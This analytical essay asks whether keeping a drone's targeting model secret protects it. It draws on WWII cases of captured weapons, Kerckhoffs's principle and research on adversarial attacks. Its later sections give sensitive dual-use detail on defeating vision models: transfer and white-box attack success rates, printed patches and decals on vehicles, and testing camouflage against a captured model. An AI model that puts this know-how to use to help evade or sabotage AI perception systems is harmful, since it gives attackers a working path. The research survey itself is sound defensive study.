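Some owners have avoided capture by not using the weapon. The British did this with "Window", strips of aluminium foil that bombers dropped to fill German radar screens with false echoes. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength resonates and returns a strong signal, so the designers had to know the radar's frequency. British paratroopers helped in February 1942 by bringing home parts of a German Würzburg radar from the French coast, and further reconnaissance established that all German radars used at most three frequency ranges.

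By then Joan Curran, a British physicist, was already working on a practical way to drop the strips. But anyone who picked one up in a field could copy it, and the heads of Britain's air defences feared that German bombers would use copies to attack London again. They kept Window out of use until the attack on Hamburg on 24 July 1943. The German guns fired at random that night, and Bomber Command lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%.

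Many aircrew probably died because of the delay. From January to April 1943 Bomber Command lost 584 aircraft to the German defences. If Window had halved those losses, about 290 aircraft and some 2,000 men would have come back. That estimate may be too high for a four-month period, because the Germans soon adapted by sending fighters to where the strips were thickest and letting the pilots search by eye.

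The delay did not keep Germany ignorant of the strips. German scientists had tested their own, called Düppel, in about 1942, and their commanders had held them back out of the same fear. The delay did protect Britain's own radar during a period when Düppel would have blinded it. By July 1943 Fighter Command had newer radars that it expected to work better against Düppel. German bombers dropped Düppel over England on the night of 7 October, 11 weeks after Hamburg, and again in the raids of early 1944, when there were too few bombers for it to matter much. They had more success at Bari in Italy in December 1943, where Düppel deceived the Allied radars.

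The Allies faced a similar problem with the proximity fuze, a small radio set in the nose of a shell that detonates the shell near a target. By one estimate, it is five to ten times as lethal as a contact or timed fuze. American warships first used it in January 1943. For almost two years, the Allies restricted it to places where the enemy could not pick up a dud. They used it first at sea and later over England, where gunners fired it at German flying bombs. They released it to the field artillery on the continent in December 1944, when Germany attacked in the Ardennes.

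The ban denied Allied soldiers in Italy and Normandy shells that burst just above the ground and reach men in trenches, though the harm is hard to quantify. But it protected Allied bombers from a German copy of the fuze, and by 1944 most of the anti-aircraft fire over Europe came from German guns aiming at Allied aircraft. At the start of the Blitz, British gunners needed an estimated 20,000 rounds to bring down one aircraft. A fuze five to ten times as lethal would reduce that to between 2,000 and 4,000.

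Withholding a weapon is worthwhile only if the enemy could exploit it in time to harm the owner. Germany surrendered less than five months after the release of the fuze, well short of the 26 months it had needed to exploit the magnetron. Releasing the fuze earlier, say in the summer of 1943, would have been much riskier.

### How long exploitation took

| Captured or revealed item | Result | Time |
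|---|---|---|
| Window, July 1943 | German use of foil strips over England | 11 weeks, with a German version already in hand |
| H2S radar, February 1943 | Naxos detector | 7 months |
| ScanEagle drone, December 2012 | Iranian copy unveiled | About 10 months |
| Monica radar, February 1943 | Flensburg detector | About a year |
| Sidewinder missile, September 1958 | Production order for the K-13 | 16 months |
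| H2S radar, February 1943 | German magnetron radar in service | 26 months |
| RQ-170 drone, December 2011 | First flight of the Saeqeh | About 3 years |

These figures mark slightly different stages in a weapon's life. An unveiling in Tehran comes earlier than installing a radar on a combat aircraft, and the K-13 took more time to reach squadrons after its production order.

The list is also a poor sample, because these captures are famous for what came of them. Histories seldom cover a captured weapon that yielded nothing, unless it was already well known. One exception is the U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. Soviet engineers set out to copy it as the Beriev S-13 and gave up with one unfinished prototype. Armies also keep quiet about countermeasures that still work, which biases the list in the other direction. Iran had reasons to exaggerate what it got from the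 RQ-170, and the dates for the K-13 rest partly on enthusiasts' websites. The cases show what captors have managed to do, but not how likely any one capture is to lead to a copy or a countermeasure.

### From hardware to trained models

A captor can copy a trained model without the main delay in copying hardware, which is working out how to make the parts. That delay is why the Soviet Union needed 16 months for the K-13 missile and Germany needed 26 for its radar. A captor who can read the model's weights can duplicate the file in seconds, and every duplicate works exactly like the original. Exploitation times for captured hardware are therefore far too long to use in planning for captured models.

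The captor still has to fit the model to a weapon. A model works best on images like those it was trained on, and these depend on the camera. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a vehicle 5 metres long and 1 km away covers about 6 pixels through a lens with a 60° field of view and about 18 through a 20° lens. A model trained on images from one camera may well miss the vehicle in images from the other. The captor can avoid this problem by buying the same camera, which for a cheap drone is usually a commercial product, but then needs software to connect the model's output to its own autopilot. That could take weeks, perhaps less if the captor has the original code and computer.

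A captor without the original training data can still adapt the model to find different vehicles, but it has to continue the training with its own pictures. This generally takes far fewer pictures than training a model from scratch. The K-13's designers were in a worse position because they had to invent a seeker. The captured model will still fall behind if the original developer keeps collecting better data, much as the K-13 fell behind the AIM-9L.

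The gap between hardware and software is smaller for countermeasures. An enemy with the weights can start looking for a weakness on a computer the same day, but exploiting it still means changing real objects. An army that finds a paint pattern to hide trucks from a captured model, for example, still has to paint the trucks. Such physical work can be difficult, as Germany found with corner reflectors. Its technicians understood the basic principle of H2S and had a working set to test against, but they still struggled to make a lake look like something else from the air.

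A drone developer can also load new weights into drones already in the depot. Bomber Command had no such option. Naxos detected the 10 cm waves of the first H2S sets, and changing the wavelength meant building a new radar. British engineers had begun work on a 3 cm version in February 1943, to get a sharper picture, and it first flew over Berlin nine months later. New weights help only if the new model differs in whatever the enemy is exploiting. If it recognises a truck by the same visual patterns as the old model, paint that hid the truck from the old model may also hide it from the new one.

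## Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

Kerckhoffs's principle began as advice to the French army about equipment it was likely to lose. Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, according to Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. In 1883 he published an article on ciphers, *La cryptographie militaire*, in a French military journal. At the time, the army wrote its secret messages with a codebook, a printed dictionary that gives a number for each word. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that many commanders could share for years, and he set six requirements for it. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

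Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. He wrote that if too many people held a system that had to stay secret, it could be compromised in any engagement one of them took part in. The army responded by limiting ciphers largely to commanders in chief, which left everyone else without one. Kerckhoffs accepted codebooks for foreign ministries, because civilised countries respected diplomats' baggage. So his objection to secret equipment depended on how likely the enemy was to get it.

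A key is useful only if it still protects the system when the enemy has everything else. Kerckhoffs showed that the keys used with some codebooks of the period failed once the enemy had the book. In his example, the book lists "colonel" as 4913 and "regiment" as 2734. The sender swaps the digits within each pair, which gives 9431 and 7243, then adds a secret number, 214, to get 9645 and 7457. A codebreaker who has the book and guesses those two words can try every rearrangement of their digits and subtract the results from the numbers in the message. The right rearrangement leaves 214 both times, and the codebreaker can then read every other message sent under that key.

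The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in his theory of ciphers, writing in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that "the enemy knows the system being used." He called this pessimistic but realistic in the long run, because one must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He also pointed out that uncertainty about the system can be counted as part of the key, so the secrecy of a design can be measured in bits. If the enemy knows that a drone runs one of eight equally likely published architectures, keeping the choice secret adds only log₂ 8 = 3 bits of key, compared with 128 bits in a common encryption key.

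American practice reportedly goes further. In a 2009 post to the network operators' mailing list NANOG, Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote that someone from the National Security Agency (NSA) had once told him the agency assumed that serial number 1 of any new cipher device goes straight to the Kremlin. The remark is second-hand, but it fits what Kerckhoffs and Shannon recommended.

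### The argument, premise by premise

Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the usual reasoning, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The design will leak.
2. A leaked design is costly to replace.
3. A key is cheap to replace.
4. Security should therefore rest on the key.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the system has a key that the enemy does not capture along with the design. This is usually true of ciphers but often false of weapons.

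It is safe to assume that the design will leak when a model is on thousands of attack drones, but this is too pessimistic for an interceptor that stays over friendly territory or a small stock of weapons that its owner has never used.

Leaked hardware designs are expensive to replace, as Bomber Command found when it needed a new radar to change wavelength. This is only partly true of model weights. The developer still has the labelled footage after a capture, so a second model costs less than the first, but someone has to train it, test it and get it to the crews. New weights also cannot fix a weakness caused by a blurry camera or by a chip too slow for a larger model.

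**A key is easier to replace than a model.** Any random string of 128 bits is as good a key as any other, so a computer can make a new one almost instantly and nobody has to test it. Random weights would almost never produce a model that recognises a truck, so a replacement model has to be trained and tested. The difference in size matters less, but it is large. The smallest standard YOLOv5 model takes up about 4 megabytes, 250,000 times as much as a 16-byte key. A replacement model may also share a weakness with the old one if both were trained on the same footage, whereas a new random key has nothing in common with the old key.

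Kerckhoffs was wary even of relying on key changes. Some officers argued that a weak cipher would do, because an order matters for only three or four hours and the army could change the key whenever it liked. He replied that a codebreaker who had solved one message could immediately read all later ones with the same key. He wrote that the ability to change keys was essential but a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people who cite the principle often forget the requirement for replaceable keys. For a drone force, the equivalent worry is that a crew at the front will still be flying last month's model because nobody has brought them the new file.

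Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy does not capture the key. Kerckhoffs wanted officers to memorise it, so that a soldier who took the machine would not get the key too. An autonomous drone has nobody aboard to memorise a key, so a captor may find it on the same circuit board as the model's weights. Shannon treats a system with only one possible key as a degenerate case with no secrecy, because the codebreaker knows as much as the intended reader. A fleet of identical drones with readable weights is in much the same position.

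Kerckhoffs's conclusion does not apply directly to an AI-enabled weapon without a key that stays out of enemy hands. Designers should still plan for the weapon's capture, which means it has to work well enough against an enemy who knows its model completely.

An enemy who gets a cipher key can usually read everything sent with it, but an enemy who captures a weapon's model may only be able to reduce the weapon's hit rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 drones hit their targets 40% of the time, and that this falls to 30% after the enemy has studied the model. The fleet still scores 3,000 hits instead of 4,000, which the owner might accept. If the rate falls to 4%, the fleet scores only 400 hits and the design has failed. Experiments are needed to find out how much an enemy's knowledge of the model actually lowers the hit rate.

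### What counts as a legitimate secret

Researchers who test defences against adversarial examples have adopted Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise them to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. A defence that survives a white-box attack will also survive a black-box one, they point out, but not the other way round. They allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it meets two conditions:

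- It is easily replaceable. If the secret leaks, the defender has an efficient procedure for generating a new one.
- It is nonextractable. An attacker who can query the system, meaning submit inputs and see the outputs, learns nothing about the secret.

Their example of a bad secret is a fixed list of random numbers that the defender adds to a model's output. An attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it from the altered output to recover the list. Random numbers are acceptable if the system generates new ones for every input, because knowing the old numbers doesn't help an attacker work out the new ones.

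A model's weights do poorly on both conditions. If the developer never replaces them, they fail the first. Frequent replacement helps, but training new weights is a slow way to generate a secret.

Replacement does not help meet the second condition. A captor who can read the storage can copy the weights directly, and one who can only run the model still learns something from every answer. If each answer is one of 16 labels, or 4 bits, and the model has 2 million weights of 16 bits each, recovering every weight exactly would take at least 8 million answers, or about three days at 30 images a second. Real detectors also give positions and confidence scores, so each answer reveals more. The attacker can also stop much earlier, since an approximate copy may be enough to find a weakness.

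An enemy who only watches a drone attack can learn much less about its model than one who captures it. They may see a few hundred decisions, but they won't know what the camera recorded or whether the model, the wind or a loose propeller caused a miss. Keeping the weights secret protects fairly well against this kind of enemy.

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe if the enemy captures the weapon? |
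|---|---|---|
| Key that only the operator knows | Yes | Yes, if no copy stays on the weapon |
| Key stored on the weapon | Yes, before launch | Only if the hardware protects it |
| Weights that the developer never changes | No | No |
| Weights that the developer changes every month | Partly | No, but the captured copy goes out of date |
| Architecture | No | No, and it is often public already |

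Researchers have also tried to build a small secret key into the classifier itself, so that developers could change a leaked key without replacing the model. The key would still have to stay secret after the weapon was captured.

### When secrecy works

The American wartime slogan "Loose lips sink ships" is the opposite advice. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to reconcile it with the cryptographers' slogan in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He concluded that both slogans are often wrong in his message announcing the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity*.

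Swire's model depends heavily on how much an attacker learns from each attack, which Swire calls L. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on a security blog, explains that Swire thinks computers differ from most physical targets because an attacker can perfect an attack on a computer and then repeat it elsewhere. A hidden defence is worth little against an attacker who has already practised on a copy, even if it works very well against someone who meets it for the first time.

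In an exchange with Swire (2004), the security specialist Dave Aitel argued that anyone who has a program can attack it as often as they like and never needs more than one copy. Swire answered that attackers do not always have a copy, for example when the program runs on someone else's computer and they have only occasional access to it. Swire's description fits a drone in flight, because the enemy gets only one brief look at it. Once the drone is captured, Aitel's description applies, and engineers can test a thousand paint patterns against it in a laboratory before painting any trucks.

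Swire ranked his variables only as high or low, but for a weapon the effect of repeated use is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that one launch gives the enemy what it needs to defeat the model, and N the number of launches. A launch benefits from secrecy if none of the earlier ones gave the model away. The expected number of launches that benefit is

S = 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^(N−1) = (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q

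For a weapon used once, S is 1, so secrecy protects the whole programme. As N grows, S levels off at 1/q. If q is 0.1%, secrecy protects at most about 1,000 launches on average, however many drones the owner builds.

| Number of launches | Share protected at q = 0.1% | Share protected at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |

The enemy also needs time to exploit what it finds. If that takes 30 days and the owner launches 40 drones a day, another 1,200 fly before the countermeasure appears. For the fleet of 10,000, this raises the protected share at q = 0.1% from 10% to about 22%. The delay helps, but most of the fleet still flies against an enemy who knows the model.

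These figures depend heavily on q, which the owner has to guess. The Shostack review makes the same criticism of L, arguing that a defender who underestimates how much the attacker is learning will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in reply that L is often hard to estimate. A developer who believes that q is 0.1% when it is 1% expects 1,000 protected launches and gets 100. The error is also hard to notice, because an enemy who has found a weakness will try to hide the fact.

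Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, offers a more theoretical defence of secrecy by comparing security to poker. A player's cards are like a key, and her habits, such as how often she bluffs, are like the design of a system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security is a game in which everyone's habits are known and only the cards are hidden. Real players study their opponents' habits and disguise their own, and Pavlovic argues that defenders can improve their odds in the same way.

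In his toy model, an attacker and a defender push against each other's borders. A defender who only reinforces the border where the attacker pushes eventually loses, but one who gives up a little ground to see how the attacker moves can win in the long run. To win this way, the defender must start with enough ground and the attacker must keep advancing into the ground he gives up. The second condition is an optimistic assumption about an enemy army. The practical lesson for a drone developer is to watch how the enemy reacts and adapt, which would be sensible even without the model.

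Pavlovic is much less hopeful about hiding software. A disguised program has to run as well as be unreadable, unlike encrypted data. He cites a mathematical proof that some programs cannot be disguised, and he assumes that attackers will be able to read the code. So even this defence of obscurity does not rely on keeping the program secret. He hopes for systems whose code is open to inspection but against which a working attack is very hard to devise.

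That hope is unrealistic for neural networks when the attacker can alter digital images, since anyone with the weights can calculate an attack. It may be more realistic when the attacker has to alter physical objects, because the attack must also work in rain and on several hundred trucks.

Pavlovic's everyday example of security through obscurity is the DVD, which closely resembles an encrypted drone. The publisher encrypts the film, but every disc has to carry the key so that players can show it. The protection lasts until someone finds out where the key is. The industry then adds features to block the copying software, or sues.

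Protection of this kind can still be worth using. Hirsch (2015), in *Kerckhoffs' Forgotten Principles*, describes a copy-protection system for video games that took unlicensed copiers more than two weeks to break, which was what the publishers had wanted. A force that launched 40 drones a day would launch 560 during a two-week delay. But while a publisher finds out that its protection has failed when free copies appear online, an army may find out only from a fall in its hit rate, which could have several other causes.

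### Not relying on secrecy does not mean publishing

People often confuse the advice not to rely on a design's secrecy with the advice to publish the design. In a letter to the RISKS Digest (2009), a forum on the dangers of computer systems, Bellovin objected that Kerckhoffs had given only the first. That is true of his famous requirement, but elsewhere in the article Kerckhoffs urged the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that students could describe to anyone they liked and that neighbouring countries could copy. He did not quite follow this advice himself, since near the end he praised a new cipher machine that an army commission was considering but declined to say how it worked.

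Kerckhoffs's argument covers the harm from countermeasures but barely addresses the harm from another state using a copied system itself. A neighbouring state that copies a good cipher makes its own messages harder to read, but the original remains just as secure. Copying a targeting model gives that state a better weapon, which is reason enough for an army not to publish its model's weights online.

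The main argument for publishing is that friendly outsiders will find the flaws first. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, warned that hiding flaws makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, modeled the claim mathematically. In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find, and bad ones exploit or sell it. A closed system is harder to examine, so it mainly attracts hackers who expect a large reward, and these tend to be the bad ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The number need not be large. If each of many hackers independently has the same small chance of examining a system, and five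 are expected to do so, the chance that nobody does is only about 0.7%.

The result assumes that good hackers exist in useful numbers, that at least some of them can examine an open system at no cost, and that the owner repairs what they report. These assumptions fit a web browser much better than a weapon. Some volunteers would surely help Ukraine test a drone model, but publishing the model would also give it to Russia without the need to capture one, and any repair would have to reach every crew. Bellovin thought that publishing source code improves security only if enough competent, well-meaning people examine it, which he considered likely for voting machines and much less clear for other systems.

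The model from Park and Park does show a danger in military secrecy. After a capture, the weights are in the enemy's laboratory, where people are most likely to exploit a flaw in the system. Friendly researchers outside the programme, who might have reported the flaw, still do not have access.

An army can avoid this without publishing anything. Citizendium's article says that the people who audit a system need its full details, but the public does not. It also notes that cryptographers, who normally dismiss claims about secret ciphers, make an exception for major intelligence agencies, which employ their own codebreakers. The NSA official's remark is consistent with this, since the agency can reportedly assume that Moscow has the first device off the production line without having to hand one over.

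A defence ministry could treat a drone model in the same way. Before buying the drone, it would give testers the weights and enough time and money to try to defeat the model with real paint, netting and vehicles. If the drone still hit often enough, the ministry would buy it and keep the weights secret anyway. Secrecy would then add some months of better performance, and if an enemy obtained the weights, the hit rate would fall to a level the ministry had already measured and accepted. A ministry that tested the drone only against people without the weights would not know how far the rate could fall.

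## What an attacker gains from knowing the model

A good cipher loses nothing when the enemy learns its design. To see whether a neural network does, one has to compare two attacks on the same model, one that uses its weights and one that does not. Let s₁ be the success rate of the best attack with the weights, and s₀ the best rate without them, for instance with an attack that transfers from a substitute model that the attacker has trained. The gain from capture is

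G = s₁ − s₀

A small G can mean that the weapon is either hard or easy to defeat. If s₁ is 10% and s₀ is 8%, the weapon works well whether or not the enemy has the model. If s₁ is 95% and s₀ is 90%, capturing the model adds little because the enemy could usually defeat the weapon without it.

### Attacks on ordinary classifiers

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, measured how the damage from an attack grows with the attacker's knowledge (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. The network sorted 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then attacked it by altering the pixels, using different information to prepare each attack.

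| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights and architecture | 8% |
| The training data and architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced its accuracy by 55 points, compared with 65 for an attacker who knew it, so G was 10 points. This may overstate what the first attacker could usually do, because the team suspected that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that any substitute trained on them closely resembles the target. Blurring the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised the target's accuracy under attack from 18% to 20%.

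Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence called shelved models. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, fields one and keeps the others in reserve in case the enemy steals the fielded one. When there were three models, each was 10 to 12% accurate under a black-box attack, barely above the 8% of a captured model and below the 18% of a single model trained on all the data.

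Larger networks are no safer. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The best transfer attack succeeded about 90% of the time, so even a perfect white-box attack could have raised that rate by only about 10 percentage points. Keeping the model secret therefore does very little to protect ordinary classifiers from attacks that use digital images.

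### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developers attack their own model, then adjust the weights so that it gives the right answer on the altered images. In symbols, they look for the weights w that solve

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |d| ≤ ε of L(f(x + d; w), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, d the attacker's change to it, ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and L the model's error. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

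RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such hardened models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 of these models with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 in the table is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps in the CIFAR tests and up to 4 in the ImageNet tests.

| Test | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
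|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

A hardened network therefore keeps much of its accuracy when the attacker knows everything about it, but it still loses some, whereas a cipher stays secure even when its design is known. The figures in the last column are upper limits, since an attack designed for one particular model may reduce its accuracy further than the standard set of attacks does. Progress also seems to have slowed. When Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

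Hardened models are less accurate when nobody is attacking, as the second column shows. On ImageNet, the most robust model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but hardened ImageNet models still trail ordinary models of the same architecture by 8.5 points on average.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how many targets the enemy treats. Suppose that a fraction a of them carry a working adversarial pattern, that the ordinary model gets all of those wrong, and that the ImageNet figures apply. The two models are then equally accurate when

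91.0(1 − a) = 78.8(1 − a) + 62.1a

which gives a ≈ 16%. If the enemy has treated fewer than about one target in six, the ordinary model is the better choice on average. Painting every sixth truck along a front is a large job, so an army could reasonably field the unhardened model first and keep a hardened one ready.

The most robust models are also too big for many drones. One of the leading models that Djilani and colleagues tested, a Swin-L, has 197 million weights and is about 60% accurate under white-box attack. A hardened ResNet-18, with 12 million weights, is 25% accurate under such attack. Better training explains part of the difference, but a developer with a $50 guidance module will probably get closer to 25%.

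### Hardening makes capture matter more

Djilani and colleagues attacked the hardened models with and without their weights, and the gain from capture was much larger than for ordinary models. The middle column covers an attacker who can submit images to the model and see its answers but cannot read the weights. Someone who captured a locked drone computer that still runs would be in that position.

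| Target | Success with the weights | With a running copy only | With neither | Gain from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Up to 100% | About 90% | About 90% | At most 10 points |
| Hardened ResNet-50 | 44% | 16% | 3% | 41 points |
| Hardened Swin-L | 26% | 13% | 8% | 18 points |

The owner of the hardened ResNet-50 is still far better off, because even after capture, attacks on it succeed half as often as attacks on an ordinary model that the enemy has never seen. But secrecy made almost no difference for the ordinary model, while attacks on the hardened one succeed 3% of the time if its weights are secret and 44% if they are captured. A developer who has hardened a model therefore has more reason to protect its weights than one who has not.

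These gains depend on the attacker's choice of substitute. The transfer attacks on the Swin-L used hardened substitutes and succeeded 8% of the time. With ordinary substitutes, the same method succeeded 0.5% of the time. The 3% for the hardened ResNet-50 comes from an ordinary substitute, so the 41-point gain is probably an overestimate. An enemy that suspects adversarial training can download a hardened model for free and start from that.

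### Object detectors

A drone has to find a truck in a wide scene as well as name it, so it runs an object detector instead of a classifier. Attacks prepared on one detector vary widely in how well they work against others. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes tests of adversarial patches, which are patterned areas that hide a pedestrian from a detector. A patch prepared on YOLOv5 worked 87% of the time against YOLOv2, an older member of the same family, but patches from YOLO models worked 4 to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different architecture. Patches prepared on D-DETR, a third type, worked about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patches prepared on YOLO models worked 16 to 62% of the time against D-DETR.

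*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports tests on detectors that recognise snacks and fruit. Patches made using Faster R-CNN succeeded against YOLOv5 at most 4.4% of the time, but patches made using a substitute trained to imitate the target's outputs did clearly better. Attacks that can alter the whole image transfer more easily between models. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports success rates of about 93% for direct attacks, and 74 to 84% for images prepared on a YOLO model and tried on three other detectors.

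An enemy who has to guess the type of detector may therefore gain a great deal from capturing one. In Ukraine that guess is often easy, because both sides build on published networks. An enemy can download the same network, train it on its own pictures of the same vehicles, and test attacks against a model closely related to the fielded one. Designers should plan for the higher transfer rates unless the owner deliberately fields dissimilar models.

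### Patterns on real vehicles

The research described so far concerns digital images, apart from some of the patch work. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which attacks would still work outdoors. In their scenario, American forces used cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. AI sorted the data and people checked the detections, while the enemy tried to make the AI miss the vehicle.

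For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of three detectors. Patches added digitally to images cut detection almost to zero. Printed patches interfered with the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because from higher up the camera could not resolve the pattern. The test was rough, since none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

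The team concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. A patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate. They also calculated that if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one frame to the next, which favors the detector, since consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

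Unlike a surveillance aircraft, an attack drone flies towards the target, so the patch grows in its camera image until it is easy to resolve. But a drone at 100 km/h covers the last 30 metres in about a second. A patch that starts to work at that distance is probably too late to save the truck.

Later tests found effects from further away. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attached printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to car roofs and filmed them from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3. The patches reduced its confidence that an object was present to between 20 and 75% of the normal level, depending on the car, the light and where the patch was placed. They don't report how often the detector missed a car altogether.

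Woo and Lee's digital results suggest how much of the roof patch's effect came from knowing the model. The detector's score for finding and locating cars, out of 100, fell from 56 to 6 with the optimised patch and to 20 with a random pattern of the same size. The random pattern required no knowledge of the model, and the drop it caused was 72% as large. Woo and Lee report no results for a printed random pattern, so the comparable share outdoors is unknown.

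*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers designed roof decals using only colours that a real printer could produce, and tested them in simulated aerial images. The decals defeated one detector, of which the researchers had full knowledge, about 5% of the time. Against three detectors whose internals the researchers had not used, the decals succeeded 3 to 6% of the time. Plain objects of the same size succeeded 1 to 5% of the time. For these detectors, G was roughly zero.

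Experiments that tailor an attack to one image exaggerate the threat, because a decal has to work from every angle and an army cannot repaint a truck for each frame of a drone's video. Shrestha and colleagues tested printable patterns against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When they designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded. A single pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. Over the full test set, the single pattern defeated the model 12.7% of the time, while a plain grey square did so 8.2% of the time.

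The outdoor test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails against tiny digital changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. The vehicle tests are consistent with this, since some printed patterns worked. But the effect outdoors was often much smaller, and much of it may have come from covering part of the vehicle. The tests were also small academic projects that used a few cars and sheets of paper. An army with the model's weights, a paint shop and several months could do better, but nobody has shown publicly by how much.

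### Decoys, smoke and private testing

Soldiers have cheaper ways to defeat a camera. Decoys, smoke and netting all work to some extent without knowledge of the model. Smoke hides a truck from any model or pilot, and netting breaks up its outline.

Zhang and colleagues repeatedly found that crude methods compared well with sophisticated ones. In their radar tests, they simulated placing corner reflectors, which Germany had used against H2S, on top of vehicles. This reduced the detector's score from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its score to 56. In the audio tests, an adversarial attack reduced a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 70%. Plain static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The adversarial attack was at a slight disadvantage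 in this comparison because it targeted software for transcribing speech, not for identifying speakers.

Poor image quality does similar harm to object detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed for other models lowered a YOLOv8 detector's score only from 37 to 33, but patches combined with ordinary image noise lowered it to 16. Dust or smoke that degrades the image may therefore help a defender more than a specially designed pattern.

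A captured model also improves methods that need no mathematics. An enemy with a running copy can find out which netting, decoys and paint work best against that model. Suppose a team has 200 ideas for camouflage, each with a 1% chance of working well. There is an 87% chance that at least one does, but the team has to find out which. If the model processes 30 images a second, the team can test each idea on 1,000 edited photographs in under two hours. It can then put the best few on real trucks and film them with the drone's own type of camera.

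Without the model, the same team has to learn from attacks at the front. Suppose a painted pattern reduces the drones' hit rate from 40% to 30%. To distinguish that from luck by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), the team would need about 350 attacks on painted trucks and another 350 on unpainted ones. Testing all 200 ideas this way would take at least 70,000 attacks on painted trucks alone. The team could test on a substitute model instead, but it would not know whether the results carried over until the drones attacked.

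Testing a trick on the battlefield also alerts the drone's owner to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer can usually retrain a model against a trick once somebody notices it, but tricks that make the model miss things are hard to notice. A captor who tests in private can prepare paint for several hundred trucks before the owner sees any of it. Neither side in Ukraine has published such tests.

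An attacker can run private tests without access to the weights. For testing decoys and netting, a locked computer that still runs is nearly as useful as a readable model.

The code around a model can matter as much as its weights. Zhang and colleagues examined a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. An attacker who found a similar rule in a captured drone's code might be able to break the drone's lock on a truck without hiding the truck.

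### Which tasks survive capture

Navigation by terrain is probably the task that suffers least when a model is captured. The captor may learn which fields the model confuses, but to use that knowledge it would have to change how roads, rivers and woods look over many kilometres. Low cloud or smoke would hinder the drone more, whether or not the captor had its model.

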